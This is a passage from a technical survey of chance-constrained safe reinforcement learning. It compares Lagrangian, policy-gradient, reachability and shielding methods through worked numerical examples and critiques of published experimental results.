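This is good evidence that the certificate is reliable, but it does not test whether memory helps. The program chose among 145 fixed battery rules in the first problem and all 256 memoryless policies in the second, and none of these use the remaining budget to choose actions. The experiments used the budget only to measure each candidate's risk. They also avoided the hard planning problem because there were so few candidates.

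The artificial problem shows again why discounting is dangerous in a safety constraint. Reaching the bad state has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.5 and γ is 0.95. By step 14 the discounted cost is 0.95¹⁴ = 0.49, which is within the budget, so reaching the bad state at step 14 or later does not count as a violation.

Lu and Yi also trained a randomised policy directly from simulated runs and then checked it on 602,267 new ones. The measured violation rate plus a safety margin came to 12.8%, under the limit of 13%. A check like this works no matter how the designer found the policy, as long as the test runs resemble the real ones.

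### What the agent has to carry

| Method | Memory | Policy | Where the limit holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L once, or the five-visit pattern | A bit or a counter | Deterministic | In every augmented state |
| Jiang and colleagues | Cost so far | Depends on the learning algorithm | At one starting state, if the fine is high enough and learning succeeds |
| Cordiano and colleagues | Two records, a clock and a penalty | Deterministic | At each starting state separately, if the policies converge |
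| Schmid and colleagues | Cost so far and time | Usually randomised | At one starting state |
| Lu and Yi | Remaining budget and time | Deterministic | On average over one starting distribution |

None of the published methods guarantees that the limit holds in every augmented state. A designer who wants this could require every entry in a table like the car's to be at most θ, but some entries cannot meet the limit under any policy. For example, a car with one unit of charge and a leg still to drive will run out on either road. The designer would have to exempt such entries, as the Waterloo problem does for unsafe states. In the car example, applying the limit to all the other entries leaves only the risk-free plan, which adds about three minutes.

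The larger state space takes much more memory and computation. Schmid and colleagues needed 225 cost levels for each of 2,500 positions, or 562,500 combinations. The battery problem has 176 states, but its table has about 1.7 million entries. Each additional budget multiplies the number of entries, so a system with three or four separate limits soon becomes unmanageable.

A controller that restarts can also lose its record of having visited s1, and it then plays L again. If this happened after every visit, the agent would in effect follow "always L", which has a failure probability of 0.886. A guarantee that depends on memory therefore holds only if the record survives restarts, and the designer has to decide what counts as a new episode.

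A deterministic policy with memory keeps part of the explainability that Lee and colleagues wanted. If the policy chose L on one visit to a state and R on the next, an investigator can find the reason in the log, which would not be possible if the choice were random. But an outside observer sees the machine act differently in the same state for no visible reason.

How serious this is depends on what the machine remembers. A driver can read a battery gauge, and it is easy to understand that the machine has already taken the risky road today. The penalty that Cordiano's vehicle carries from its starting point, or the future value that McMahan's agent must deliver, means little to anyone but the designer. If people must predict what a machine will do, we would accept some loss of reward to limit its memory to things they can see or name.

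## How do Lagrangian and policy-gradient methods treat a chance constraint?

A table with an entry for every state, time and remaining budget soon becomes too large for a real machine. A common alternative is to charge the agent for failing and adjust the charge during training. If P is the failure probability from a given start and θ is the limit, the program maximises the Lagrangian

L = V − λ × (P − θ)

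The multiplier λ is the price of a failure and is never negative. For a fixed λ, the problem has no constraint, so any standard learning algorithm can work on it. After each round of improving the policy, the program updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (P − θ))

The Lagrange multiplier rises while the policy fails more often than the constraint allows and falls while the policy is within the limit. The step size η sets how fast the multiplier changes.

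*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) changes λ more slowly than the policy, so that the policy can adapt to each value of λ. It trains the policy with a discounted penalty but updates λ using the original constraint. Geibel and Wysotzki had suggested a similar split. In one test, a simulated rover had to cross a grid without hitting rocks, and the shorter routes passed more of them. With the crash probability limited to 1% or 50%, the method learned faster and more steadily than a direct Lagrangian method.

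### A multiplier that never settles

Suppose that episodes in the two-state example start in s1, that θ is 0.85, and that in each round the program picks the better of the two memoryless deterministic policies. The two have equal Lagrangians at

λ = (2.985 − 1.585) / (0.886 − 0.588) = 4.70

"Always L" is better when λ is below 4.70, and "always R" is better when λ is above it. Suppose λ starts at 0 and η = 1. "Always L" exceeds the limit by 0.036, so λ rises by 0.036 per round and passes 4.70 after 131 rounds. The program then switches to "always R", which is 0.262 under the limit. One round of "always R" lowers λ by 0.262, which brings it back below 4.70, and the program returns to "always L". It then plays "always L" for seven or eight rounds for every round of "always R".

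A smaller η makes the changes in λ smaller, but the policy still jumps. Over many rounds, the failure probability averages 0.85 and the value averages −1.755. An engineer can achieve these averages by saving all the policies and drawing one at random at the start of each episode, which is the single coin toss described earlier. An engineer who keeps only the last policy has an 88% chance of getting "always L", which has a failure probability of 0.886.

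The naive filter oscillated because it evaluated each action as if it would be used only once. Here P is exact for the whole policy, and the problem is that no memoryless deterministic policy has a failure probability of 0.85.

Letting the program learn a probability of playing L doesn't solve this problem. By our calculation, "always L" beats all policies with slightly different probabilities while λ is below 5.01, and "always R" does so while λ is above 4.41. A method that makes small improvements therefore stays at one of these policies too long, then moves all the way to the other. Tessler and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their updates converge to a policy within the limit. But such proofs normally require the best policy to change smoothly with λ, and in this example it jumps.

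### Policies that no price selects

Every allowed policy has P − θ ≤ 0, so for any λ the maximum of the Lagrangian is at least the best value within the limit. The dual value is the lowest of these upper bounds. For the two memoryless policies, it is −1.755, at λ = 4.70, while the best allowed policy is worth −2.985, which leaves a duality gap of 1.23. With memory, the dual value is −1.736 and the best deterministic policy achieves −1.751, so the gap shrinks to about 0.015.

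In this example, the designer can still find the best allowed policy by fixing λ anywhere above 4.70. In other examples, no value of λ works. One is the robot with four roads, whose best plan within its limit is to hurry at roads B and C. Hurrying there saves 2 minutes per percentage point of risk, compared with 2.33 at road A. If λ sets a penalty slightly above 2 minutes per point, the robot hurries only at A. If the penalty is slightly below 2 minutes, the robot hurries at A, B and C and exceeds the limit, so no λ makes it hurry at B and C without A.

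The Lagrangian method works well for the robot that crosses road u and then road m. Any fixed multiplier λ between about 24 and 227 minutes per failure selects "hurry at u, wait at m", because the method compares whole plans. Recursive constraints and adaptive hysteresis missed this plan when they started by waiting at both roads. However, the automatic update doesn't keep λ in that range. The plan's 4% risk is below the 5% limit, so λ keeps falling until it reaches about 24 and the robot hurries at both roads. Then λ rises again. A sensible program would therefore save the best policy that has passed a safety check.

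A single λ also sets the penalty for failure from only one starting state. If episodes start in s2, both policies are within the limit, so λ falls to zero and the program chooses L in s1. A limit in every state would need multipliers that vary by state.

### Learning from failed episodes

To improve a neural network, the program needs to know how P changes with each of the network's parameters. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derive what they believe is the first explicit formula for the gradient of the probability of staying safe throughout an episode. Let F be 1 if an episode fails and 0 otherwise. In terms of failure, their formula is

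∇P = E[ F × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a, and the sum runs over the steps of the episode.

The probability of an episode is the product of its transition probabilities and its action probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on the network. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the transition terms drop out when we differentiate with respect to the network's parameters. The program therefore needs no model of the environment. It runs some episodes and makes the actions in the failed ones less likely.

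If an agent plays L in s1 with probability 0.5, each L adds 2 to the sum and each R subtracts 2. The average sum over all episodes, counting safe ones as zero, is 0.284. Raising the probability of L by one percentage point therefore raises the failure probability by about 0.28 percentage points.

When failures are rare, this average is very noisy. Suppose an agent takes a risky action half the time, and this action leads to failure in 0.2% of cases while the alternative never does. The failure probability is then 0.1%. The table gives our calculation of the number of episodes needed to estimate the gradient with a standard error of 10%.

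| What the program multiplies the sum by | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 1 if the episode was safe, otherwise 0 | 100 million |
| −1 if the episode failed, otherwise 0 | 100,000 |
| The exact probability of staying safe after the action | 100 million |
| The same probability minus 1 | 100 |

All four have the same average. The top row is the formula as Chen and colleagues write it. Nearly every episode is safe, so nearly every episode contributes a large positive or negative term unrelated to danger. Counting failures removes these terms.

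In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, the same researchers replace the outcome of the rest of the episode with a learned estimate of the probability of staying safe. The agent can then learn from the safe part of an episode that later fails. They prove that this reduces the variance of the factors in the table, but acknowledge that the proof leaves out the ∇ log π terms. In our example, the estimate helps only after we subtract 1. Even then, 100 episodes is too optimistic, because the program has to learn the estimate from failures. Measuring a probability of 0.1% to within 10% of its value alone takes about 100,000 episodes.

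The algorithm updates the policy and λ after every episode. In a navigation task with five obstacles and a limit of 5%, a safe episode lowered λ by 0.0001 and an unsafe one raised it by 0.0019. With the simpler gradient, λ settled at about 20, so training must have included at least 10,500 unsafe episodes out of 250,000, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

They also trained a simulated lunar lander to keep its speed below 0.9 for the whole landing with a probability of 95%. Without a constraint, it did so in 84.3% of landings. A limit on expected cost raised this to 89.0%, the simpler gradient to 93.3%, and the refined one to 95.3%, with a return close to the unconstrained one. The price of safety was higher in one of the Safety Gym tasks:

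| Method | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.79 | 80.6% |
| Limit on expected cost | 5.63 | 89.4% |
| Refined probability gradient | 6.76 | 94.3% |

The theory behind the algorithm guarantees only that the policies produced during training meet the limit on average, which is weaker than these results suggest. In the two-state example, the flipping policies meet the limit on average even though 88% of them exceed it. The proof also assumes that the program nearly maximises the Lagrangian before each change in λ, but in the experiments it took a single step between changes.

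### Steering the multiplier

*Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) treats setting the multiplier λ as a feedback control problem, like cruise control. The controller sets λ based on the excess Δ = P − θ. The older penalty method uses λ = K × Δ, which is proportional control. The Lagrangian method adds up Δ over all rounds, which is integral control.

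Proportional and integral control both have known weaknesses. Under proportional control in the two-state example, λ reaches 4.70 only if K exceeds about 130. If K is smaller, the program stays with "always L" and breaks the limit forever. A larger K makes it switch to "always R", which removes the excess, so λ drops to zero and "always L" returns in the next round. Integral control tends to overshoot. Under a limit of 0.1%, one round with a failure probability of 50% adds 0.499 to the sum. Once the policy never fails, the sum falls by only 0.001 per round, so the agent remains overcautious for another 499 rounds.

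Peng and his co-authors combine the two:

λ = max(0, K₁ × Δ + K₂ × I)

where I is the running sum. They also stop the sum from growing when the excess is large, a technique called integral separation. In their simulation, an excess above 0.2 adds nothing to I, and one between 0.05 and 0.2 counts at 30%.

No setting of K₁ and K₂ would make the method settle on a policy in the two-state example, because neither deterministic policy has an excess of zero. The method suits problems with continuous actions, such as how hard to accelerate, because a small change in a deterministic policy usually changes P only slightly. The policy can therefore settle at the limit.

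In their simulation, a car had to stay more than two metres behind another for 40 steps of 0.1 seconds, with a probability of 90% or 99.9%. The penalty method missed both targets at both tested values of K. The Lagrangian method roughly met them, but oscillated at 90%. The combined method met both without regular oscillations and earned more reward than the Lagrangian method. Its probability of staying safe at the 90% target was 90.0 ± 1.8% over five runs, so some runs probably ended slightly below the target.

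The program could differentiate through the simulation because it used a known model of the cars and a smooth approximation of the safe-or-unsafe outcome. It reached a 99.9% probability of safety in about 250 rounds, at least five times faster than a version without the model. Each round estimated the failure probability from 4,096 simulated runs. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, about four runs fail, and the estimate's standard error is half the permitted probability.

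They then tested a policy with a target of 99% on a real wheeled robot. The robot avoided a moving obstacle in five scenarios, including two in which the obstacle drove at it or blocked its way. This is encouraging, but a robot that collides in 10% of runs would still have a 59% chance of passing five tests.

### Three substitutes

Many designers avoid probability gradients by imposing a stricter constraint that is easier to handle. Markov's inequality is the simplest basis for one. For a cost C that is never negative,

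probability that C ≥ d is at most E[C] / d

By Markov's inequality, keeping the expected cost at or below 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 ensures that the probability of a cost of 10 or more is at most 5%. The bound is exact only if every episode costs either 0 or 10. The limit of 0.5 rules out a policy that always costs 1, although that policy never comes near 10. In Lu and Yi's battery experiment, the budget was 0.30 and the permitted probability was 15%, so the inequality gave a limit of 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045 on the expected cost. This limit kept the comparison method from ever reaching the best policy.

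Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks at the bad episodes only. At a level of 5%, it is the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes:

CVaR = min over z of [ z + E[max(C − z, 0)] / 0.05 ]

If this average is below 10, at most 5% of episodes can cost 10 or more. Setting z = 0 shows that CVaR is never more than E[C] / 0.05, so a CVaR limit is never stricter than the one from Markov's inequality, apart from ties. The CVaR limit can still be too strict, because CVaR also depends on how far the worst episodes go over the budget.

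| Policy | Probability of 10 or more | Expected cost (limit 0.5) | CVaR (limit 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always costs 1 | 0 | 1.0, rejected | 1, allowed |
| Costs 12 in 4% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 4% | 0.48, allowed | 9.6, allowed |
| Costs 20 in 4% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 4% | 0.8, rejected | 16, rejected |

The designer may want to reject the last policy. A chance constraint does not distinguish a cost of 20 from a cost of 20,000, but CVaR does.

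The union bound applies when the agent must stay safe at every step. The probability of ever being unsafe is at most the sum of the probabilities of being unsafe at each step:

probability of any violation ≤ Σ (probability of being unsafe at step t)

For a limit of 5% over 100 steps, this bound requires an average risk per step of at most 0.05%. If the steps are independent, the bound is only slightly too strict, since the true probability of an unsafe step during the run is then 4.88%. It is much too strict when unsafe steps cluster. The robot that spends ten steps in the forbidden zone each time it enters may enter with a probability of only 0.5%, although the chance constraint allows 5%. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* uses this bound as a limit on the average share of safe steps. In its navigation tests, constraining the probability directly gave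 higher returns at the same level of safety.

The Waterloo limit needs none of these substitutes, because P is already an expected cost.

### Deterministic policies with continuous actions

Rozada and colleagues apply the Lagrangian directly to deterministic policies in the atomless MDPs described earlier, where deterministic policies can do as well as stochastic ones from a fixed starting distribution. They prove that the duality gap is zero if some policy satisfies the constraint with slack.

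A zero duality gap doesn't determine which policy the program should choose. If we again stretch s1 into the one-metre strip and leave out the discount, the optimal multiplier is 5.67 and the best policy plays L on 82.4 centimetres. But with this multiplier, every way of dividing the strip between L and R gives the same Lagrangian value, including L everywhere. With a slightly different multiplier, the program plays either L everywhere or R everywhere, so it flips between them as before.

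Their remedy is to add a small penalty on large actions and a term that steadies λ. We can see how the first helps with a vehicle that chooses a speed a between 0 and 1, earns a and fails with probability 0.1 × a. Without the penalty, the best speed jumps from 1 to 0 as λ passes 10. If we subtract 0.05 × a² from the reward, the best speed is

a = 10 − λ

for prices between 9 and 10. A limit of 5% then leads to λ = 9.5 and a speed of 0.5, with no flipping and no coin.

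The convergence proof relies on this kind of smoothness. It assumes that the combined value of reward and constraint is concave in the action, or becomes so with a strong enough penalty, and that small changes in the action have limited effects. An obstacle straight ahead can easily break concavity, since steering left or right is better than going straight. A stronger penalty can restore concavity, but the result that the proof guarantees is then further from the optimum.

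Under these assumptions, the last policy, not just the average, comes within ε of the optimum after a number of updates roughly proportional to 1/ε⁶. When the program learns from simulated runs, the bound on the number of runs grows as 1/ε¹⁸. For an error of 0.1, that is 10¹⁸ runs, ignoring constants, so the theorem is of little use for estimating practical training times.

In practice the method did better than this bound suggests. Rozada and his co-authors tested it for 40,000 updates on steering an agent to a target with limited velocity, and for 10,000 updates on slowing a simulated fluid with a limited control budget. In both tests, the oscillations died down and the final policy met the constraint. A standard Lagrangian method earned about the same reward but kept oscillating and violated the constraint at the end. These constraints limited expected discounted quantities from one starting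 distribution. If the constraint limited a failure probability instead, discounting would reintroduce the error that makes unsafe policies look safe.

### Average safety and the final policy

More recent guarantees still often concern averages. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) studies agents that have to estimate the limit itself, such as a car in a country with unfamiliar traffic laws. Over T episodes, both the lost reward and the total violation of its Lagrangian method grow roughly as √T, so running 100 times as many episodes cuts the average violation to about a tenth. But the total includes negative violations, so cautious episodes cancel dangerous ones. By this measure, the flipping program in the two-state example has almost no violation in the long run.

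Lu and Yi's policy-gradient method for chance constraints trains a randomised policy that takes the remaining budget and the time as inputs. The target during training is a violation probability 2ρ below the limit, where ρ is a safety margin. The method then tests the trained policy on new episodes and returns it only if the measured violation rate plus ρ/2 is within the limit. Training is only guaranteed to end near a point where small changes no longer help, and that point may be far from the best policy.

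The test needs 2 × ln(2/ζ) / ρ² episodes for one constraint, where ζ is the accepted probability that the test goes wrong. With ρ = 0.01 and ζ = 0.05, that is about 74,000 episodes. If the failure probability is limited to 0.1%, ρ has to be below 0.0005, and the test needs at least 30 million. A test designed for rare events can need far fewer episodes. If a fixed policy completes 3,000 independent episodes without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure probability is below 0.1% for the starting states in the test.

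## How do deep learning methods try to keep every state safe?

A policy can meet a limit on average and still be dangerous from some starting states, like the car on the mountain road. The same can happen in the two-state example. Suppose half the episodes start in s1 and half in s2. The average failure probabilities are

always L: 0.5 × 0.886 + 0.5 × 0.620 = 0.753
always R: 0.5 × 0.588 + 0.5 × 0.412 = 0.500

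Both are under 0.85 and "always L" earns more, so a method that limits only the average chooses "always L", which breaks the limit from s1.

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, found a similar problem between episodes. In two Safety Gym tasks, at most 10% of the agent's actions were allowed to be dangerous. In the car task, a standard Lagrangian method with a single multiplier met the limit on average, at 9.8%, but 47 of its 100 test episodes exceeded it. With a separate multiplier for each state, 8 did. In the button-pressing task, 66 episodes exceeded the limit with a single multiplier and 3 with separate ones.

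Some of this improvement probably came from extra caution. The new method's average rate was about 6% in both tasks, so fewer episodes would have exceeded 10% anyway. Its return in the car task was also lower, at 7.5 compared with 11.0. A single multiplier with a limit of 6% would have been a fairer comparison.

### A multiplier for every state

With a multiplier λ(s) for each state, the program maximises the average over starting states of

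V(s) − λ(s) × (P(s) − θ)

Each λ(s) rises while state s exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. A continuous space has infinitely many states, so Ma and colleagues train a neural network to map each state to its multiplier. They limit the expected discounted cost from each state, but we can limit the failure probability in the same way.

As we saw for the two-state example at θ = 0.85, starts in s2 alone lead to a multiplier of zero and the action L, while starts in s1 alone need a multiplier above 4.70 to make R better. But both kinds of episode use the same action in s1. If they are equally common, R is better overall only when λ(s1) is at least

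[(2.985 − 1.585) + (2.985 − 2.054)] / (0.886 − 0.588) = 7.82

The multiplier at s1 must also offset the reward that episodes starting in s2 lose because of R. Separate multipliers put the limit in the right place, but the policy still flips whenever λ(s1) crosses 7.82, as it did with a single multiplier.

One of the proofs in *Feasible Actor-Critic* leaves out this compromise. It assumes that a sufficiently flexible policy can be the best one for each starting state separately. At λ(s1) = 6 and λ(s2) = 0, such a policy would have to play R in episodes from s1 and L in episodes from s2, which a memoryless policy cannot do. The proof concludes that a limit in every state allows at least as much reward as a limit on the average. Another theorem in the same paper implies the reverse, because any policy that meets the limit in every state also meets it on average. In our example, the best value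 averaged over both starts is −1.820 with the averaged limit and −2.985 with a limit in each state. The proof also assumes convexity, which this example lacks, but a designer should still expect the stricter limit to reduce reward.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their training oscillates. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that the multiplier network makes this worse. Raising the multiplier at a hazard also raises it in safe states nearby. Once the agent avoids the hazard, it collects less data there, and the network may stop assigning the hazard the high multiplier it needs.

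The ALaM method makes two changes. It adds a penalty of (ρ/2) × e², where e is the excess over the limit, so that the policy responds to a violation before the multiplier has adjusted. It also calculates a target for each sampled state, max(0, λ + ρe), and trains the multiplier network to match it. In the two-state example, "always L" exceeds the limit at s1 by 0.036, which is only 0.0013 when squared. By our calculation, the penalty would stop the flipping only if ρ were above about 3,600, but ρ never exceeded 5 in the experiments. The convergence proof excludes such cases by assuming that reward is concave and cost is convex in the policy, and that the network can represent the multipliers exactly.

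Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with five training runs each. It balanced reward and cost better overall than seven other methods, including the network from *Feasible Actor-Critic*, and its training was visibly steadier. These results are good evidence that the method reduces oscillation in practice, but weaker evidence that it keeps every state safe, because the scores are average costs per episode. They also allowed a discounted cost of 0.1 from each state, instead of zero, to avoid excessive caution. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state can meet that limit even if a violation is certain to occur 230 steps later.

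### Suppressing the reward

The uniformly constrained MDP of Zhou and colleagues limits the expected discounted cost after every state and action that the agent can reach. To make training practical, they weight the multiplier for each state-action pair by how often the policy visits that state and takes that action. If the multipliers could take any value, they would cancel this weighting, since a pair visited a thousandth as often could have a multiplier a thousand times larger.

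But their algorithm, objective suppression, replaces the multipliers with a fixed formula. For one kind of cost, with Q_C(s, a) the expected cost of an action, it scores the action by

e^(−κ × Q_C) × Q − w × Q_C²

where the designer chooses κ and w. As the expected cost rises, the reward counts for less and the cost for more. At κ = 3, an action with an expected cost of 0.5 has an effective multiplier more than 200 times that of an action with a cost of 0.01. The limit itself no longer appears in the formula, so a designer who wants a 1% limit has to find suitable settings by trial and error.

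The formula also works poorly with negative rewards, because suppressing a loss makes it smaller. Suppose two actions return −3, but one has an expected cost of 0.1 and the other has none. At κ = 1, the reward term is −2.71 for the risky action and −3 for the safe one, so the risky action scores higher unless w is at least 29.

Zhou and colleagues added objective suppression to Recovery RL, an earlier method that switches to a separate recovery policy when the estimated cost is too high. They tested it in a driving simulator, with three training runs per method:

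| Method | Reward | Collisions | Time out of lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | 159 | 0.55 | 63.0 |
| Recovery RL | 125 | 0.24 | 33.4 |
| Objective suppression | 83 | 0.078 | 13.0 |

Collisions fell by two thirds compared with Recovery RL, but the reward, which measures progress along the route, fell by a third, so collisions per unit of progress fell by about half. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot had 33% fewer collisions and 5% less reward.

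On driving data from the company Nuro, the method improved the collision rate by only 2% over Recovery RL, and harsh braking by 38%. Nuro then used the method on a fleet of real vehicles. The paper reports performance similar to the simulation but gives no figures. These 2024 results suggest that the method makes driving safer on average, but they don't show that it satisfies the constraint in every reachable state.

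### Learning which states can be safe

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so no policy can brake in time for an obstacle that appears 30 metres ahead. Reachability methods learn which states make a safety violation unavoidable. They train the policy to limit the damage in those states and to stay safe in all others.

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to random environments. A network estimates φ(s), the probability that even the safest policy will violate a constraint at some point. Where φ is 0, the agent must maximise reward without any violations. Where φ is 1, it minimises the expected discounted cost. In between, the method weights the reward objective by 1 − φ and the cost objective by φ.

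The method has no threshold for an acceptable risk. In the two-state example, φ is 0.588 in s1 and 0.412 in s2, and no policy can bring the cost to zero. The multiplier therefore rises to the maximum the program allows. If that maximum is high enough, the agent plays R at every θ, even at θ = 0.9, where L would be safe and earn more.

Minimizing expected cost also does not always minimize the probability of violation. Ignoring the discount, a route on which the robot enters a forbidden zone with probability 0.05 and stays for ten steps has an expected cost of 0.5. The method would select a route on which the robot enters with probability 0.3 and stays for one step, because its expected cost is only 0.3, although the robot is six times as likely to enter the zone.

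Ganai and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy in a finite MDP. The proof requires the network for φ to learn more slowly than the policy but faster than the multiplier. In their experiments, changing the learning rate for φ by a factor of 10 or 100 in either direction reduced the reward. With the right rate, the method had no violations in a task where a simulated robot had to run below a speed limit, and it earned more reward there than the other safe methods. In the button-pressing task, another method earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations.

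*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) applies this approach to learning from a fixed set of recorded data. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) combines it with diffusion models, which can represent complicated distributions over actions. Under its strict definition of safety, a policy may choose actions at random as long as every action it might choose is safe. The paper notes that its trained networks only approximate the set of safe actions and do not guarantee safety by themselves.

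### Blocking dangerous actions

A shield checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces the action if it is too risky. It works with any policy, so the agent can learn freely while the shield is in place. Classical shields block every action that could lead to failure, which is often far too strict when the environment is random.

A common alternative, called a δ-shield, calculates the probability of failure if the agent takes a given action and then follows the safest policy. It allows the action if this probability is not too many times higher than that of the safest action. In s1, the probabilities are 0.824 for L and 0.588 for R, a ratio of 1.4, so a shield with a maximum ratio of 1.5 allows L on every visit. Like the lexicographic test described earlier, the shield is stable but doesn't enforce the limit.

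*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that when some risk is acceptable, no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and never interfere with a policy that already meets it. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit on the probability of death is 0.5. An agent that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms is within the limit, whichever room it is. A shield that never interferes with such agents has to allow the fatal action in both rooms, so it also allows an agent that takes it in both and always dies.

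A shield has information only about the room the agent has entered, so it must assume something about the other one. Heck and colleagues compare several assumptions. Optimistic shields assume the safest behaviour elsewhere and block too few actions to guarantee that the risk stays within the limit. Pessimistic shields assume the worst and do guarantee this, but in the experiments they allowed no more actions than classical shields. The most promising shields are restrictive at first and gradually allow more of the action histories they encounter, while keeping the total risk within the limit, but they can require a very large record of histories. The guarantee covers one starting state and depends on known transition probabilities.

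Deep learning methods usually replace those known probabilities with a safety critic, a network that estimates the danger of each action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses a critic that estimates danger over a fixed number of future steps, and changes an unsafe action as little as possible to correct it. Such a critic can miss dangers that build up beyond its horizon, as with the patrol robot's shortcut.

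*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) applies a critic to options, short behaviours that last several steps. In a driving task with a school and a military zone to avoid, the method had 87% fewer violations over all of training than the same learner without a shield, and 83% fewer than a Lagrangian version. It had almost no violations when the critic was trained in advance. An untrained critic has to learn about danger from violations, so training it in advance matters if the agent learns in the real world.

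### Critics that are too cautious

Engineers often make critics overestimate danger as a precaution. If the critic rates nearly everything as dangerous, its estimates no longer guide the policy toward safer actions. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) raises the estimates mainly where the critic is uncertain and the expected cost is high. For the most uncertain examples, it also estimates the cost from similar examples where the critic is more certain.

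| Task | Cost limit | Cautious critic: reward | Cautious critic: cost | New critic: reward | New critic: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 6.56 | 1.03 | 6.55 | 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 8.65 | 5.28 | 8.84 | 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 5.48 | 5.57 | 6.38 | 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 6.45 | 6.49 | 7.69 | 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | −1.53 | 3.91 | 3.92 | 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 4.13 | 2.71 | 3.76 | 0.20 |

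Reward was clearly higher with the new critic in three tasks, which supports the diagnosis. Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer safety violations, but in the two button tasks that figure is relative to an agent with no safety constraint. Compared with the cautious critic, the cost was 3% lower in one button task and 8% higher in the other. The average cost also exceeded the limit in four of the six tasks.

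### A limit on paper and a limit in a test

These methods promise different things, and most of them train a randomised policy:

| Work | What the constraint limits | Policy | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Expected cost from each starting state | Randomised | Reward and cost, under convexity |
| Zhang and colleagues | Any violation, relaxed in the tests | Deterministic in the proof, randomised in the tests | Convergence, under convexity and with exact networks |
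| Zhou and colleagues | Expected cost after every reachable action | Randomised | No guarantee that the limit holds |
| Ganai and colleagues | Any violation, where avoidable | Randomised | Convergence to a local optimum |
| Heck and colleagues | Failure probability from one start | Any | Some shields enforce the limit, if the model is correct |
| Bethell and colleagues | Expected cost | Deterministic | None |

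Even when the constraint covers every state, researchers train the program on one sample of states and test it on another. Zhou and colleagues tested each driving method in 50 simulated drives. A situation that arises in one drive out of 1,000 has a 95% chance of not appearing in any of the 50.

More testing helps, but checking a limit in every state takes a great deal of it. As we saw, 3,000 episodes without a failure are enough to be 95% confident that the average failure probability is below 0.1%. If we divide the state space into 1,000 regions and want the same confidence in all of them at once, we need about 9,900 episodes from each region, or nearly ten million in total, without a single failure. Even that would only bound the average failure probability within each region. A test that searches for dangerous states may find problems much sooner, but finding none doesn't prove that none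 exist.

### Switching off the randomness

An engineer who needs a deterministic policy might train a randomised one and then always take its most likely action. In the two-state example, the policy that takes L with probability 0.824 has a failure probability of exactly 0.85 from s1, and always taking L raises this to 0.886. The policy that takes L with probability 0.321 becomes "always R", which is safer but lowers the value from −2.41 to −2.985.

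With continuous actions, engineers often use the average action instead, which can be even worse. If a policy passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the average action goes straight into the obstacle.

*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyses how removing a policy's randomness changes the Lagrangian. It assumes that rewards and costs vary smoothly with the policy. That is plausible when the randomness is a small amount of steering noise, but not when the policy randomly chooses which side of an obstacle to pass.

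Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, give an explicit bound for a hybrid truck whose battery must end each trip at 55.0% charge, plus or minus 0.2 points. If the final charge misses this band, let the miss be its distance from the nearer edge. Then

miss without randomness ≤ average miss with randomness + ½ × C × (total variance of the actions)

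C measures how sharply the actions' effect on the final charge can curve. If the effect is linear, C is zero, and the deterministic policy misses by no more than the randomised one does on average.

An invented example shows the effect of curvature. Suppose a random change of size u in the engine's power adds u² points of charge, and the truck makes 100 such changes, each with a variance of 0.005. Together they add 0.5 points on average. A truck that would otherwise finish at 54.5% then finishes close to 55.0%, and is within the band on over 99% of trips. Without the randomness it always finishes at 54.5% and misses the band by 0.3 points, so the randomised policy passes its test only because of the noise.

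In an earlier version of Rownak and colleagues' method, the multiplier could fall to zero while the randomised policy passed its test, even though the deterministic policy had left the band. They now keep the multiplier above a fixed minimum and evaluate the deterministic policy directly. In a representative training run, it finished within the band on all six test routes for each of 32 trade-offs between fuel use, wear and emissions. Other researchers should also test the deterministic policy directly, because a randomised policy's safety test is weak evidence about the deterministic one that an engineer installs.
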